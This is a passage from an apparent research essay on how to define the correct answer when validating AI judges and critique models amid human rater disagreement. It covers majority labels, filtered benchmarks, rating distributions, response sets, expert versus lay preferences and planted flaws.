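The usual standard is the majority label, which treats the most common verdict as correct. If each comparison has one right answer and each rater finds it 85% of the time, the majority of ten raters would be right 99.5% of the time. The majority label is also simple to compute and lets different judges be compared on the same test.

When a pair splits raters evenly, the majority choice depends on who happened to take part. A judge that disagrees with that choice hasn't necessarily made an error, since another group of raters might agree with it. Majority voting also can't correct for flaws that most raters miss.

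Kraus and Kroll propose handling rater disagreement according to the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise to remove. But identifying sexist language draws on people's experiences and beliefs, so disagreement carries information that is lost when only the majority label is kept. They list "What is a good meeting summary?" as a subjective task. But they warn against treating every dissenting label as an opinion, because people get tired and make mistakes on subjective tasks too.

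This advice is harder to apply to topic-based summaries, because raters can disagree about both the accuracy and the coverage of the same summary. A majority vote on whether the summary has a flaw combines these disagreements, so separate labels for accuracy and coverage would make the result easier to interpret.

#### What keeping only agreed items does

Many benchmark designers drop the items on which raters disagree, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but also leaves easier items. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) shows how much easier those items are. Five people labelled each chatbot reply, and the researchers compared an AI judge's verdict with the most common label.

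| Raters who chose the most common label | Judge matches it, yes or no | Judge matches it, graded scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 75.5% | 34% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% |
| All 5 | 93% | 63% |

All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the items, so the judge's yes-or-no agreement over the whole dataset must have been between 80% and 83%. The same judge would score 93% on a benchmark that kept only the unanimous items.

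Filtering doesn't even guarantee that the remaining items have a correct answer. Suppose a benchmark keeps every pair on which three raters agree. In the split reading, it would keep all the pairs with a real consensus (50% of the total) and the quarter of the evenly split pairs on which the three raters happened to agree (another 12.5%). One in five of the remaining pairs would have no right answer, and no judge could reliably score above 90%. In the one-truth reading, 99.5% of the remaining labels would be right. The benchmark would be the same size in either case, so its designers couldn't tell from its size which reading applied.

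The discarded pairs also matter most for measuring a GD gap. A model choosing between two of its own drafts usually has to compare texts of similar quality, which people tend to disagree about. A judge's accuracy on pairs that raters agree on will therefore overstate how much it can improve the model's writing by selecting drafts. Creative-writing benchmarks that keep only pairs with a clear difference in votes or scores share this problem, so even the modest results of AI judges on them may be too high.

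### The full spread of ratings

Researchers can keep all the ratings instead of choosing a winner, and ask a judge to predict how they are distributed. If 60% of people prefer one story and 40% the other, the correct answer is 60/40. This standard is appealing for fiction because it doesn't treat a minority as mistaken. A judge that predicted disagreement accurately could also send those items to a person.

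Using the full distribution of ratings requires many ratings per item, however. If readers overall are evenly split between two stories, five raters will still vote 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time. The distribution also includes careless ratings and shared errors along with real differences of opinion. And it doesn't settle what to train a model to do, because a developer who knows that readers split 60/40 between two endings still has to decide which one the model should write.

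Current AI judges are poor at predicting human disagreement, though the clearest 2026 evidence is about emotions, not text quality. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each, and compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of labels from three to five people per comment. The models did fairly well on emotions that people state explicitly, such as gratitude. But their uncertainty correlated only weakly with human disagreement (0.20 to 0.24). A much smaller model trained on the human labels reached 0.47, though it may have seen some of the same comments in training. Having so few people label each comment lowers all these correlations, but it can't explain why the smaller model did about twice as well as the others.

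The spread of a model's repeated answers may be a poor guide to human disagreement. It measures randomness in one model's output, whereas human disagreement comes from differences between people. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared sampling repeated answers with asking a model directly what percentage of people would say yes. On items that strongly divided people, the direct question gave the more accurate split in 98% of matched comparisons.

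Ni and colleagues also found that models trained to reason on tasks with definite answers were worse at predicting how human raters split than ordinary models built on the same base. On the divisive items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. The training may have taught them to look for one right answer. But asking ordinary models to think step by step helped, so reasoning itself isn't the obstacle. One of the five datasets recorded which chatbot replies people found more helpful. On that dataset, showing models five labelled examples never improved the predicted split, so a few human labels may not be enough to teach a judge where people disagree about quality.

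AI judges may also pick a side when no side has a majority. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that people are likely to disagree on, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When five models answered the questions themselves and could choose a neutral option, they mostly did. When the same models judged two short texts arguing for opposite answers, they usually preferred one text, even though they could declare a tie.

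That difference may not reflect bias, because one of the texts may have been better argued, and a judge can prefer a text without agreeing with it. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges paid most attention to reasoning and presentation, which supports this explanation. A model trained on such verdicts will still learn to take the side that is easier to argue well. Having two models debate before the verdict didn't help much, since the judges tended to keep their initial view.

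### Several reasonable ratings

A single person may also think that more than one verdict is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. The Transitioners critiques are a likely example, because a careful rater could defend either the view that a one-sentence answer should have mentioned Transitioners or the view that one sentence can't mention everything.

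Most rating tasks force a choice, so a rater who thinks "yes" and "no" are both reasonable has to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, which is every rating the rater considers reasonable. In their model, a rater facing a forced choice first forms a response set, then selects one option from it by some habit, such as giving the benefit of the doubt. People and AI judges may form the same sets but have different habits for choosing from them.

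Suppose a person rates 100 summaries as relevant or not relevant. Fifty are clearly relevant, 10 clearly aren't, and 40 could reasonably go either way. The person rates those 40 as relevant, which makes 90. Judge A also thinks the 40 could go either way but rates them as not relevant, so it matches the person on only 60 summaries. Judge B thinks all 40 are clearly relevant and matches the person on all 100. Judge B would score higher on a forced-choice test, even though judge A agrees with the person about which summaries are clear and which could go either way.

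Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes two practical uses that motivate such comparisons: deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property is. It also reports that when judges rated the fluency of a news summary negatively, the chance that they would also have accepted a positive rating ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge.

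The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on how raters are assumed to respond. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets under a range of assumed rating habits. The experiments therefore show that forced-choice ratings can lead to a poor choice of judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

Response sets take more effort to give than single ratings. A lenient rater can also call every rating reasonable, so that no judge is ever wrong and the ratings provide no training signal. Response sets also don't show which of two reasonable ratings a person prefers, and even a slight preference may be worth knowing when choosing between drafts.

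Some of the paper's recommendations require much less annotation. If the task offers a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie", raters can record their uncertainty instead of making an arbitrary choice. Where forced choices already exist, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for about 100 items did almost as well as having response sets for every item. Saunders and colleagues already allowed ties when raters compared answers, but required a yes or no when raters judged whether a critique was helpful.

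### Experts, lay readers and individuals

If raters disagree because some are better judges, the obvious standard is the experts' verdict, since experts notice faults that others miss and are often more consistent. In fiction, however, experts and ordinary readers can have opposite preferences.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 people trained in graduate creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compare excerpts by human writers with excerpts by AI models. When the models were prompted with instructions and examples, the trained readers preferred the human writing, with odds of roughly eight to one on quality, while the general readers preferred the AI writing, with odds of 1.8 to one.

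*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a closely related study, found that experts preferred the human text for its quality in 82.7% of comparisons, and lay readers in only 44%. A judge that always chose the human text would be right most of the time if scored against the experts, but less than half the time if scored against the lay readers. Whether a model has a positive GD gap could therefore depend on who scores its choices.

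After the researchers trained the models further on the books of particular authors, both experts and general readers preferred the AI writing, and the difference between the two groups on quality fell from 38.7 points to 6.7. Experts were therefore not rejecting writing simply because a machine had produced it. The reversal applies to a certain kind of AI prose, which general readers like and experts don't. The two studies have nearly the same design, so they aren't two independent confirmations.

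There is a reasonable case for preferring the experts here, because they were responding to something they could all see. In the 2025 study, trained readers agreed with each other moderately well on quality, with a kappa of 0.41, while general readers agreed barely more than chance, at 0.08. But people with the same training may also share its conventions, so their agreement doesn't show whether they are applying a convention or have an insight into quality. For a story meant for general readers, it's not clear why the experts' preference should count as correct.

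The choice of raters can matter even when it doesn't change how systems rank. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that groups of annotators disagree a great deal about individual items, and that leaderboards with few systems hide the disagreement. For example, two groups could each prefer system X to system Y in 60% of pairs, and so rank the systems identically, while disagreeing on as many as 80% of the pairs. That would be harmless for a leaderboard but serious for best-of-N, where the judge has to choose correctly on each item.

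The low agreement among general readers also suggests a different standard, where the correct verdict is the one the person using the text would choose. This suits matters of taste better than any average does. When raters disagree, each rater's choice is the correct answer for that rater, and a judge could in principle get each one right.

Using individual preference as the standard takes a lot of work, because a judge has to learn each person's preferences from that person's own ratings. The person's consistency limits how well the judge can do, and the judge can learn nothing from someone who picks randomly between two endings. Individual preference is also a poor standard for accuracy. A reader who prefers a fluent summary with a wrong date would presumably stop preferring it after learning about the error, so the initial preference is the wrong one to satisfy.

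### Standards that don't depend on a vote

Planted flaws avoid the problem of agreement, because whoever planted the flaw knows it is there whether or not any rater sees it. They are therefore the best protection against blind spots that raters share. OpenAI's unassisted raters missed most of the flaws planted in misleading summaries, so a majority of those raters would have been a poor standard. The discriminator also beat critiques at telling the misleading summaries from honest ones, which makes it less likely that the positive CD gap on ordinary summaries comes only from raters' shared errors.

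Planted flaws test only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. They may also be easier or harder to find than a model's natural mistakes, and planting flaws doesn't work for matters of taste.

Saunders and colleagues suggest treating the verdicts of better-informed raters as correct. This standard is broader because these raters can judge natural flaws as well as planted ones, and coverage as well as accuracy. Relying on them differs from trusting experts' taste, because their advantage is facts that they can show to the other raters.

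The method also helps to separate hard questions from those with no answer. If disagreement about a summary mostly disappears once raters have read the passage carefully, it came from missing information. If people who all know the passage well still disagree, they have no single verdict to use as the correct answer for the other raters. Experts don't always agree either. The original reviewers of the ICLR submission in Wang and colleagues' study gave it widely differing scores.

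None of these standards fits a whole summary or story. Planted flaws and informed raters suit the parts that someone can check, majority labels suit cases where errors are independent, and response sets or individual preferences suit the rest. A CD gap calculated from one overall verdict mixes these parts. The gap measured on Saunders and colleagues' summaries could therefore reflect a difference in detecting errors, in predicting what raters like, or both.

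### Could critiques reconcile raters?

Saunders and colleagues suggest that critiques might reduce disagreement among raters. Raters sometimes disagree because one of them has missed something, such as an unfamiliar slur or an implication. A critique that points it out gives them all the same information, so their verdicts may converge.

The same paper raises the main objection, which is that on subjective tasks, raters who know all the same facts may still want different things. An answer that nobody would criticise may then be impossible, at least until someone decides how to resolve disagreements. A summary of the eight-day story that mentions the Transitioners will satisfy one reader and seem cluttered to another. Training a model until it draws no accepted critiques would push it back and forth between their preferences, or towards those of whichever reader rates more answers.

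The 75% figure partly supports the objection. If critiques turned vague differences of opinion into questions that people could settle, raters should agree about critiques more than about answers, and they didn't. However, the figure comes from asking which of two critiques was more helpful, which requires judging importance. Raters might still agree about whether a critique is true. They also didn't discuss the critiques or revise their verdicts on the answers, so the figure doesn't test reconciliation directly.

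If raters agreed more after reading critiques, that wouldn't prove the proposal right either. The annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment also agreed more once they saw an AI's suggestions, probably because they followed its advice. A fairer test would give different groups different critiques of the same answers. The groups should reach similar verdicts if the critiques supply missing facts. If each group instead moves towards what its own critiques emphasise, agreement within groups only shows that the critiques influenced the raters.

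Critiques can probably resolve disagreements about accuracy, where raters can check the passage, and sometimes about coverage, where a rater may have overlooked a point they would agree is important. They are unlikely to resolve disagreements about style or plot, but they can still narrow them. For example, two raters who give the eight-day answer different marks may both accept that it omits the Transitioners and disagree only about how much that matters.

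Saunders and colleagues think critiques could also help when raters disagree. If a model can list everything that someone might object to, each rater only has to rank the objections by how much they care about them. A developer could then adapt the model to each person's ranking.
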